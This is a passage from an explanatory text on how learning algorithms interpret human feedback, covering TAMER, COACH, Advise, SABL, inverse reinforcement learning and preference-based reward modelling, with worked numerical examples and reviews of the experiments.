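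Making a trained learner behave badly again could help separate the two explanations for why ratings fade. A tired trainer should stay quiet, while a trainer who responds to changes in behaviour should start rating again. Knox, Glass and colleagues ran a similar test in *How humans teach agents*, with 79 people who trained TAMER to play Tetris. In the first group, the learner always made the move with the highest predicted rating. In the second, it chose worse moves whenever its trainer began rating less often. In the third, the learner also made worse moves, but their timing followed the rating frequency of a trainer in the second group, so its own trainer did not affect the timing.

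Rating frequency did not differ significantly between the groups across the full sample. But many of the learners had never learned to play, so a deliberately bad move would hardly have stood out. Knox and colleagues then removed the unsuccessful trainers and those matched with them. Among the 36 people left, trainers whose learners made deliberately bad moves in response to silence rated more often than trainers whose learners always played as well as they could. The difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and the researchers had selected this subset by performance. The result is some evidence against pure fatigue as the explanation, but it does not rule it out.

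Another possibility is that teachers deliberately stop rating once the learner seems good enough. In a separate experiment with 57 people, Knox and colleagues told some that they were teaching the learner and others that they were critiquing a recording. Critics have no learner to teach, so they have no reason to stop once it has learned enough. Yet both groups rated equally often, and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1. This is evidence against deliberate stopping but not against the advantage reading, because critics can notice improvement as well as teachers can. The instructions also told people to press a key for good and bad moves, which made ratings unlikely to become much less frequent in either group.

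Trainers may also give fewer ratings because they are less motivated. Li and colleagues report that telling trainers how their learner performs compared with other people's can greatly affect their engagement. A falling number of ratings is therefore weak evidence about what each rating means.

The balance of praise and blame raises a more serious difficulty. By definition, the advantages of a learner's own actions average out to zero:

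Σ π(a | s) A^π(s, a) = 0, summed over every action a

If ratings were advantages, a robot that picks evenly among the three routes would receive about +2.7, +0.7 and −3.3, and praise and blame would cancel out over time. But in every condition of both Tetris experiments, Knox and colleagues found that praise per move outweighed blame when measured by size, so a few harsh ratings did not offset many mild ones.

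Trainers could produce some of this surplus by comparing an improving learner with its earlier, worse behaviour. That cannot explain why trainers also praised Tetris learners that never became good, or why, in the experiments by Ho and colleagues, praise for correct steps never fell to zero, even after seven perfect days. The advantage reading is better at predicting whether ratings rise or fall as a learner changes than at predicting which behaviour trainers will rate as zero.

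### What a trainer gains by rating this way

Professional animal trainers deliberately give policy-dependent ratings. MacGlashan and colleagues take three strategies from behaviour analysis, the field that studies such training, and show that advantages reproduce all three. The table of ratings above includes an example of each.

*Diminishing returns* means praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. The short route's rating falls from +6 to 0 along its row. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this saves the trainer work and removes the need to separate training from use, because the trainer has no more ratings to give once the robot has learned the route.

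*Differential feedback* means giving larger improvements larger ratings. In the first column, the short route earns +6 and the middle one +4, so the learner can tell which change matters more. *Policy shaping* means praising an imperfect action while it improves on the learner's current behaviour and criticising it once it no longer does, as in the middle row. This guides the learner even before it has found the best action, which is useful for a robot with very many possible movements.

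### COACH: the trainer as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from ratings of this kind. An actor-critic program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, a human trainer's ratings replace the critic's estimates.

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy and ρ for the return that the learner expects from the start of the task. The learner improves by nudging θ in the direction in which ρ rises fastest, the gradient ∇ρ. Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that

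∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, with later visits discounted. The learner cannot compute this sum directly, because it would need the value of every action in every state. It can estimate the sum from experience, though. As it acts, it encounters states and actions in proportion to how often its policy leads to them. Dividing by π(a | s) corrects for the fact that it takes favoured actions more often, so each step yields one estimate:

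[∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] Q^π(s, a)

One may also subtract from Q any number v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so if some rise, others must fall by as much, and

Σ_a ∇π(a | s) v(s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

The subtraction therefore makes no difference on average. Choosing v(s) = V^π(s) turns Q into the advantage. COACH then replaces the advantage with the trainer's rating, f:

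Δθ = α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the change. If the ratings equal advantages on average, the policy reaches a local optimum, which no small change would improve. A rating of zero, or no rating, leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose the robot keeps one number per route and picks each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. All three numbers start out equal. If α = 0.1 and the ratings are advantages, a trip changes the numbers on average by about +0.09 for the short route, +0.02 for the middle one and −0.11 for the long one. The middle route's number rises at first, though more slowly than the short route's. Once the average trip takes fewer than 5 steps, the middle route's rating turns negative and its number starts to fall.

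Because v(s) can be chosen freely, COACH does not require ratings to be true advantages. It depends only on the differences between the ratings of different actions in the same state. A trainer who compares each route with the best one gives ratings of 0, −2 and −6, and these produce the same average update at the fork as the ratings of a trainer who compares each route with the robot's current habits. So the low ratings in the steady condition need not distort COACH's learning, as long as the raters would have marked the dog's other options down by the same amount. Fatigue that makes a trainer skip ratings at random only slows learning. Since only the differences matter, COACH's successes, like TAMER's, show that people's ratings order actions sensibly, but they are not strong evidence that people rate actions against the learner's current behaviour.

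### Reaction time and long sequences

Live training needs two additions, which MacGlashan and colleagues include in a version called Real-time COACH. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to rate, so the program applies each rating to the action from d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one rating can affect several of them:

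e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s), taken d steps back

θ ← θ + αfe

With λ = 0 the rating affects a single action, and with λ near 1 it also affects actions taken much earlier. In a simulated grid where ratings came only at the goal and on a few forbidden squares, COACH did poorly with λ = 0 and reasonably well with λ = 0.9. The trainer can also switch between traces of different lengths, for example by using a separate button for each.

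A trace has a drawback, because it brings back some of the summing that TAMER avoids. If the trainer gives +1 for every step and λ is 0.95, the choice at the fork collects 2.9 points for the short route, 4.5 for the middle one and 7.4 for the long one, so the robot learns to take the long route. True advantages don't cause this problem, because the learner's later actions have an average advantage of zero. The general surplus of praise is therefore no longer harmless once COACH uses a trace. Shah and colleagues also fault COACH for ignoring the discount factor, and they offer a corrected variant.

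### The TurtleBot comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer used buttons on a game controller to give ratings of +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so a rating's effect on past actions halved with about every half second further back. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the rating kept about 70% of its effect on actions two minutes back and could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

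With COACH, a robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. The other two combined simpler parts. One was going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the other, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

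TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. It tended to lose what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it had no way to apply one rating to a long sequence of actions.

To show how the forgetting could happen, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by quickly pressing the reward button many times, which TAMER adds up into one large rating, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects together, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

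In TAMER, a positive rating can make an action less likely. Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. If the trainer then rates staying 1, that rating is positive but much lower than predicted, so it lowers the prediction for staying. Once that prediction drops below 3, the robot prefers to drive. In COACH, by contrast, any positive rating makes the action more likely.

A trainer who practises diminishing returns would cause the same problem at the fork. The robot earns +4 for an early try at the middle route and, much later, 0 for the short route, which is by then its habit. TAMER would compare the two ratings and go back to the middle route, at least until new criticism corrected its prediction. Shah and colleagues note that the best action at any given moment has the highest advantage, so TAMER would choose correctly if it could keep up with the changing ratings.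 It goes wrong when it compares ratings from different times. In a simulation that used computed advantages as the ratings, 29% of TAMER's runs showed no improvement in 100 attempts at the task.

The robot study is more a demonstration than a fair comparison of COACH and TAMER. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, the strategies COACH was built for. Someone who knew TAMER equally well might have kept their praise constant and avoided the forgetting. The paper also gives no success rates over repeated sessions. The study shows that an expert using these strategies can train a robot quickly with COACH, but it doesn't show how well COACH would work with an ordinary user.

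### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network that worked from raw images in the video game Minecraft. Part of the network first learned to compress 10,000 game images and then stayed fixed, so the trainer's few ratings only had to adjust the small part that remained. A bonus for keeping the action probabilities close together let a handful of ratings visibly change the learner's behaviour.

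Deep COACH also stores each rating with up to ten preceding steps and learns from it repeatedly. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage reading, because an old "good" may be relative to habits that the learner has since dropped. The program adjusts for how much more or less likely each stored action has become, but the theory behind this adjustment requires the learner to sample its actions from its policy. Deep COACH always took the most probable action instead, because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge. The stored ratings occasionally caused lapses, but the learner almost always recovered.

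Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 ratings. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, did not reliably learn either task. Ratings became less frequent as behaviour improved and more frequent again when it got worse. This pattern is expected if ratings express advantage, but not if they became less frequent because of fatigue.

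But the two trainers were again co-authors of the paper and knew the theory. On the gold-block task they gave mostly blame at the start, whereas the untrained people in Thomaz and Breazeal's cooking experiment gave mostly praise. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-experts to future work.

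## Ratings read as evidence about the right behaviour

TAMER and COACH both learn from the size of a rating. A learner can instead treat "good" as evidence that the action was right, from someone who is sometimes wrong. It then has no total rating to maximise, and repeated praise only increases its confidence that the action was right. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, people successfully trained action-signalling learners, which worked this way. Methods that treat ratings as evidence infer either the right action or the reward function that makes it right.

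### Counting approvals and criticisms

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, which collects "right" and "wrong" labels for individual actions. They assume that the rater knows the right answer and that each label matches it with probability C, independently of the other labels. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, then

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

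Suppose the rater is correct 80% of the time and has given the short route two more approvals than criticisms. The probability that this route is right rises from 0.5, before any labels, to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each criticism divides them by 4. If the rater is correct only half the time (C = 0.5), the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5.

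Since an approval and a criticism cancel, twelve approvals and ten criticisms count the same as two approvals and no criticisms. But the longer record should worry a designer, because a rater who is right 80% of the time would criticise a right action ten or more times out of 22 in fewer than 1% of cases. The rater may be less reliable than that, or may have changed standards, for example by praising the middle route while the robot kept taking the long one and criticising it once the robot did better.

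A second version of the formula applies when the rater has only one right action in mind, so that evidence for one route counts against the others:

P(a is the right action) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δₐ

If C = 0.8 and the short route has two net approvals, the middle route one, and the long route one net criticism, their weights are 16, 4 and ¼, which give probabilities of 79%, 20% and 1%. This is Luce's rule again, where an option's worth quadruples with each net approval.

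Advise was designed for learners that also receive ordinary rewards, such as points in a game. It takes the probability that an action is best, as inferred from the labels, and multiplies it by the learner's own estimate of that probability. Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher to test Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger against three methods that turn labels into numerical rewards. They scored each method on a scale where zero means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every step correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the steps and got 80% of those right, Advise still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09), but another method beat it in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13).

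The method that added labels to the game's reward sometimes left Pac-Man moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

Advise needs an estimate of C, the probability that a teacher's label is right. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, the labels barely helped. With that estimate, a lead of two approvals gives an action only a 0.60 probability of being right. Setting C to 1 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that overestimating C can leave a learner with a poor policy, especially when labels are rare.

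Their simulated teacher made exactly the random errors that the formula assumes. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 people, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. With C set to 0.7, the people's labels helped the learner more than a simulated teacher's labels for the same videos.

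| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and criticised any departure from it, including moves that would also have won, while people approved of several good strategies. This favours judging each action separately, as their version of the formula did, over assuming that the rater has a single right action in mind. It also shows that the simulated teacher was a weak standard, so the comparison is less informative about how accurate people are.

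### What silence means

The people in that experiment gave no label 30% of the time. Advise ignores those steps, as COACH does, but a missing label can be informative. Many dog trainers reward correct actions with treats and don't respond to mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, the dog can conclude from the lack of a reaction that it did nothing wrong.

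Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built this into SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). In their model the trainer first judges whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks it was right says nothing with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises. A trainer who thinks it was wrong says nothing with probability μ₋ and otherwise blames. So

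P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who misjudges 5% of actions, praises 90% of those that seem right and blames 10% of those that seem wrong will stay silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. A learner that starts with even odds on the middle route, and hears nothing after taking it, should lower its belief that the route is right to 14%. If the trainer instead praised 10% and blamed 90%, the learner should raise that belief to 86%. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent whether an action seems right or wrong (μ₊ = μ₋), silence is uninformative. Explicit praise raises the belief to 95% in every case.

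SABL has to be told the trainer's habits. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. In some situations, praise and blame have already shown which action is right, so the learner can check how often this trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions, then apply the answer elsewhere. In each state it ends up choosing the action with the highest

w₁ × (praises − blames) + w₂ × silences

where w₂ is positive if this trainer's silences tend to follow right actions and negative if they tend to follow wrong ones. With w₂ = 0, the rule ranks actions by the same count that Advise uses.

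In two studies, volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase off rats that appeared at twelve points around the screen. The right action was to run to the side the rat came from. In the first study, SABL learned the complete behaviour in 53% of sessions. Two programs that averaged ratings as if they were rewards learned it in 17% and 19%. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot.

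SABL's lead in that study came from how it handled explicit ratings. It assumed equal habits, so it ignored silence just as the other two programs did. Part of its advantage may have come from using only the last rating in each trial, which let trainers undo a slip, whereas the other programs added up every press.

The second study is the better test of whether an algorithm can learn from a trainer's silence. I-SABL learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions, significantly more than SABL's 23%. The study was small, with 26 people who finished training at least one dog. It also recruited many people with experience of training dogs, who were likely to withhold treats from a dog that went the wrong way.

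Trainers' feedback habits varied a great deal between groups. Across both volunteer studies, trainers mostly praised right actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions, and responded to both in 93. Paid participants recruited online, who trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, responded to both in 86% of sessions and gave mostly praise in only 11%. These participants were silent less often, and their silence was probably less informative to the learner.

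A learner that wrongly guesses a trainer's habits can learn much more slowly or fail. Loftin and colleagues simulated a trainer who mostly praised, in a grid where the learner had to discover the intended task. I-SABL, which infers the trainer's habits from the feedback, needed 69 steps on average. SABL needed 153 when it ignored silence, and it failed in most runs when it treated silence as approval.

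Cederborg and colleagues found that taking silence as approval gave better results than taking it as criticism, even after they had told people that Pac-Man would take it as criticism. They give a reason to doubt that this is evidence of a natural human habit. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so even a made-up record that labelled every action "good" did better than one that labelled every action "bad". Taking silence as approval may have helped merely by drawing the learner towards moves it had seen.

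Both versions of SABL also assume that a trainer's habits stay fixed. One of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers described rewarding every correct response at first and only some of them once the dog had improved. A learner that has classed its trainer as someone who ignores mistakes would then take each missing reward as evidence of a mistake. In the example above, each press of "good" multiplies the odds that the short route is right by 19, and each silence divides them by about 6. If the trainer goes quiet after ten presses because the robot has learned the route, 17 silent trips are enough to make the robot abandon it.

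### Advice on which way to change an action

Telling a robot that its action was wrong doesn't help it much if it can steer at any angle. A teacher can give more information by indicating which way to change the action, such as further left or slower. COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH) uses this kind of feedback. It shares only its acronym with the COACH of the previous section.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, describe the method and extend it to robots that learn from camera images. For each part of an action, such as its direction or speed, the teacher gives a signal h of −1, 0 or 1. The program then trains the policy towards a new target:

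target = a + h × e

where a is the action the robot took and e is a step size that the designer sets. The teacher does not have to know the right angle, only on which side of the current one it lies.

The original method also learned to predict h in each state and scaled its corrections by the strength of the prediction. If the teacher keeps saying "left" in the same state, the prediction approaches a full "left" and the policy moves by a full step, but if the advice alternates, the prediction stays near zero and the policy hardly moves. Consistent advice counts for more than contradictory advice, much as it does in Advise.

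The version for camera images, D-COACH, stores past corrections and trains on them repeatedly instead. Ten people used the arrow keys to train a simulated racing car and a small simulated road-following robot, in sessions of up to 20 minutes. One experienced teacher also trained a physical version of the robot from scratch in six minutes.

Storing corrections causes a problem because a later correction can make an earlier one out of date. Suppose the short, middle and long routes lie from left to right, and the robot is heading into the long one. The teacher says "left", and the program records the middle route as its target. Later the robot takes the middle route, the teacher says "left" again, and the program records the short route. Whenever the program reuses the first correction, it pulls the robot towards the middle route, which the teacher never said was correct.

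*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) criticises this family of methods for treating such targets as optimal, and points out that designers often have to discard all but the most recent corrections. Its alternative, CLIC, treats a correction as a set of acceptable actions. The first "left" rules out the long route and leaves the other two. The second rules out the middle route. Both exclusions remain valid however the robot changes, so the learner can keep and combine them.

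A correction could also be read as a comparison in which the corrected action beats the original. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues argue that this reading uses too little of the information in the correction. When a robot has a continuous range of actions, comparing two of them gives almost no information about the rest, so a policy can satisfy the comparison while still favouring bad actions that nobody compared.

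### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

A list of right actions does not tell the robot what to do at a fork that nobody has rated. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find out what the person is after. The usual input is a demonstration, for which the person takes the controls. The learner assumes that the demonstrator acts almost optimally for a reward function that it cannot see, and asks which reward function would make that behaviour likely. The standard feedback model is

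P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

This is the logistic choice rule for any number of actions, with the optimal action value as the score. For someone who loses 1 with every step, β = 1 again gives chances of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 for the short, middle and long routes. A lower β describes a more careless person, with chances of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23 at β = 0.1. At β = 3, the person takes the short route more than 99% of the time.

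If demonstrators never made mistakes, a reward of zero for everything would fit any behaviour, since every action would be optimal. The noisy rule allows for occasional mistakes and also penalises this empty explanation. Under this rule, someone who does not care how long the trip takes would choose each of the three routes a third of the time, so a person seen on the short route probably does care.

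The table shows how this works for three hypotheses that start out equally likely, with β = 1 and a single demonstration.

| What the person wants | Belief after a short trip | After a middle trip | After a long trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the door soon (−1 per step) | 72% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Does not care (0 per step) | 27% | 71% | 25% |
| To spend time on the way (+1 per step) | 0.2% | 4% | 74% |

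Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed keeping a probability for every candidate reward function in this way, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A closely related method, from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, then looks for the reward function that makes the observed paths most probable. The two feedback models agree at this fork because there is only one decision and nothing random. Ziebart and colleagues developed their method for records of real driving, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect, and used it to infer drivers' route preferences and guess destinations from partial trips.

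Ratings can support the same inference. Loftin and colleagues tested this in a 15-by-15 grid, where the trainer could have any of 48 goals and any of four rules about which obstacles to avoid, giving 192 possible tasks, each with its own best policy. A "good" on one square raises the probability of every task for which that move was right, so the learner can also infer something about squares it has never visited. With a simulated trainer who usually responded, I-SABL identified the task after about 44 steps.

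A learner that has identified a goal can also find another way to reach it if someone blocks the usual route. This flexibility is the one real advantage of treating ratings as rewards, and the learner gains it without trying to collect praise.

### Ratings as choices from a set

Jeon and colleagues apply their feedback model, in which a person chooses among options linked to behaviours, to nearly everything someone might do to a robot. They call this reward-rational choice:

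P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour linked to that option)

The designer has to specify the links and the options, some of which the person may never have consciously considered.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour linked to each option |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | What each clip shows |
| Demonstrates the task | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot while it moves | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
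| Reaches for the off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Rates the robot | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the rater expected |

For a rating, the set therefore has two members, and the formula becomes

P("good") = exp(βr(path taken)) / [exp(βr(path taken)) + exp(βr(path expected))]

Jeon and colleagues reject treating ratings literally as rewards because, they say, studies show that people judge a robot against their expectations. But the learner cannot observe those expectations. Suppose it starts with even odds that the rater wants the robot at the door soon or wants it to take its time, and the rater then rates the middle route "good". If the rater expected the long route, the learner should put the probability that the rater is in a hurry at 98%. If the rater expected the short route, the probability should be only 12%.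 If either expectation is equally likely whatever the rater wants, it should be 55%, barely above the initial 50%.

The formula also predicts that when a robot does exactly what the rater expected, the chance of "good" is 50%, because the two rewards are equal. A rater who expects a perfect trip and gets one should therefore press "bad" half the time. That does not fit the experiments by Ho and colleagues, in which people kept praising a dog that had already learned the path. The set of options also leaves out silence, although the set for the off switch includes doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge more generally that when the options are implicit, the designer may get them wrong and the robot may learn a worse reward function.

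What a learner infers from a correction can depend heavily on the set of options it assumes the person chose from. Suppose a robot is about to take the long route, and the person, who may only want to help a little, shows it the middle one instead. If the set contains only these two routes, a person in a hurry would choose the middle one 98% of the time and an indifferent person 50% of the time. Starting from even odds, the learner becomes 66% sure that the person is in a hurry. If the set contains all three routes, as it does for a demonstration, those probabilities are 12% and 33%, and the same correction lowers the learner's belief from 50% to 26%.

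This framework lets the learner combine different kinds of feedback. It can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, a push and a rating, each with its own β, as long as they are independent given the reward function. It can also work out which kind of feedback to collect next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons became more useful once the learner had a rough estimate of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adopts the same framework and describes almost every type of feedback as a choice from a set.

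The formula scores whole paths by their reward. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that links options to single actions and scores them by Q*, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Reward-rational choice, like the logistic choice rule, therefore does not specify which score the person has in mind.

### How random are people's mistakes?

Every method in this section attributes a surprising rating to chance. If mistakes really are random, they will average out as more ratings are collected, and the learner only needs to know roughly how common they are.

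Wrong ratings are not very common on an easy task. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of explicit ratings were wrong in their volunteer studies and 3.4% in the largest comparison among paid participants. Both figures are well below the 20% and 30% in the examples from Policy Shaping. But the trainers could see at a glance whether the dog had run towards the rat, and few tasks are that clear.

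Whether mistakes are independent matters more than how often they occur. In a footnote, Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. If mistakes are independent and C = 0.8, ten approvals of the middle route make the odds that it is right about a million to one. If the rater instead has a settled opinion about each action, and 80% of those opinions are correct, later approvals only repeat the first, and the probability after ten is still 80%.

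Asking more people does not help if they share the same mistake. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, for example, raters praised any step onto the path. A learner that treated these ratings as independent evidence would become increasingly certain that walking backwards along the path is right.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a version of the same problem. A person who wants to reach the door quickly may wrongly believe that the middle route is the shortest and take it every time. After ten such trips, a learner that started with even odds and uses β = 1 calculates that indifference is about 30,000 times as likely as a wish to arrive soon. Lowering β barely helps. At β = 0.1, the ten trips favour the right explanation by only about 1.4 to 1, because every positive β still makes the route that is actually shortest the most likely choice for a person in a hurry. The noisy rule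 can represent people who often miss the best action, but not someone who reliably prefers a worse one.

A button press can also mean something the model leaves out. One of Loftin and colleagues' trainers kept mixing up the buttons at first, which fits the assumption of random error fairly well. Another complained of bad timing, which doesn't fit, because late presses regularly land on the following action and SABL makes no allowance for delay. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people deliberately used the rating button to encourage the learner or to comment on what they thought it was about to do. Giving them a separate button for encouragement made the remaining ratings fit the learner's assumptions better.

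More recent work on robots shows that even ordinary imprecision can be harmful when a flexible policy is trained to treat each human action as exactly right. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a policy that can represent almost any pattern of preferred actions. When they trained it to reproduce noisy human actions exactly, it learned a sharp preference for each one and missed the better action among them. In simulations and on real robots, their set-based method did about as well as the best existing methods when the human input was accurate, and substantially better when the input was noisy, was incomplete or gave only a direction.

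That result supports asking for less precision in each piece of human input, though it is less reassuring about errors that all point the same way. A set of acceptable actions can allow for random errors around the right one, but a teacher who keeps saying "left" when the robot should go right will steer the learner towards the wrong set. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

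## Comparisons in reward modelling: outcomes or decisions

In RLHF, raters most often choose between two pieces of behaviour. They don't have to decide what counts as zero on a scale, so someone who praises everything can't distort the data by being generous. But raters may still compare different things. One may pick the clip in which more went well, while another picks the clip in which the robot made better choices.

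### Fitting a reward model to choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a reward function, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They hired contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractor picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. An answer typically took three to five seconds.

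Three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the learner acted and adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third trained a reward model, a neural network r̂(s, a), to fit the choices collected so far. The model scored a clip by adding up its predicted rewards, and the logistic choice rule converted the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the person would prefer one to the other.

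Training minimised the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log P(the rater's choice), with a tie counted as half a choice for each clip. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the rater's choice. For a single comparison, the loss is 0.13 if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it gave 12%. A model that always guesses 50% has a loss of 0.69 per comparison.

A surprising choice raises the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip and lowers it for every step in the other, all by the same amount. One comparison therefore can't show which step the rater liked. The network has to learn that from many comparisons that combine the steps differently.

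Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. This lowers the probability for a lead of 6 from 99.8% to 95%. They trained several reward models at once and asked raters about the clips on which the models disagreed most.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the learner did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

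A clip's score is its partial return, and the method assumes that raters consider only what happens inside the clip. An earlier method by Wilson and colleagues scored clips by how close they came to an unknown target policy, which is more like judging decisions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's choice is harder to interpret because their clips usually began in different states.

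One result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that raters looked further ahead than the method assumes. In the driving game Enduro, a learner trying random moves rarely passes another car, so it seldom receives the reward for passing. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the learner trained on their choices beat the one trained on the game's own score. A rater who counted only the points inside each clip would have called many of those pairs of clips a tie.

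### Scores that look past the end of the clip

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash into the wall has not happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

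Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, and applies the same logistic rule. At the fork, the first steps all have the same partial return, but a rater who follows regret picks the first step of the short route over that of the middle route with probability 0.88.

Regret ignores luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has still made a poor decision, and the winning clip gets the same regret as a losing one. A rater might reasonably prefer the winning clip all the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore treat a third score, change in expected return, as a model in its own right:

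change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

It measures how much the learner's prospects improved or worsened over the clip, including the reward it collected along the way. It accounts for where the clip leads, as regret does, but also credits good luck, as partial return does.

When chance plays no part, change in expected return equals negative regret. All three models then make the same predictions for clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the task, such as whole trips from the fork to the door.

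Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training treats each response as a single decision, which in effect removes the differences between the models. The differences matter more for robots, games and long conversations.

A designer can also create these conditions on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare whole runs of a task instead of short clips, to reduce the harm from a wrong model of the rater. But each answer then covers every step of a long run, so it is harder to tell which steps influenced it.

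### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues call a model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, made by raters who follow the model exactly, would always be enough to work out which policies are best. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model is unidentifiable in several situations.

In the first situation, a learner can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. If the prize is 11, the gamble averages +0.5 and is the better action. If the prize is 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better.

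| Prize | Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Safe action | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | Gamble, wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 11 | Gamble, loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| 9 | Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Gamble, wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Gamble, loses | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |

A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so the learner can't infer from those choices whether to gamble. Ranking by change in expected return gives the same order and has the same weakness. A rater who judges by regret ranks the safe action last when the prize is 11 and first when it is 9.

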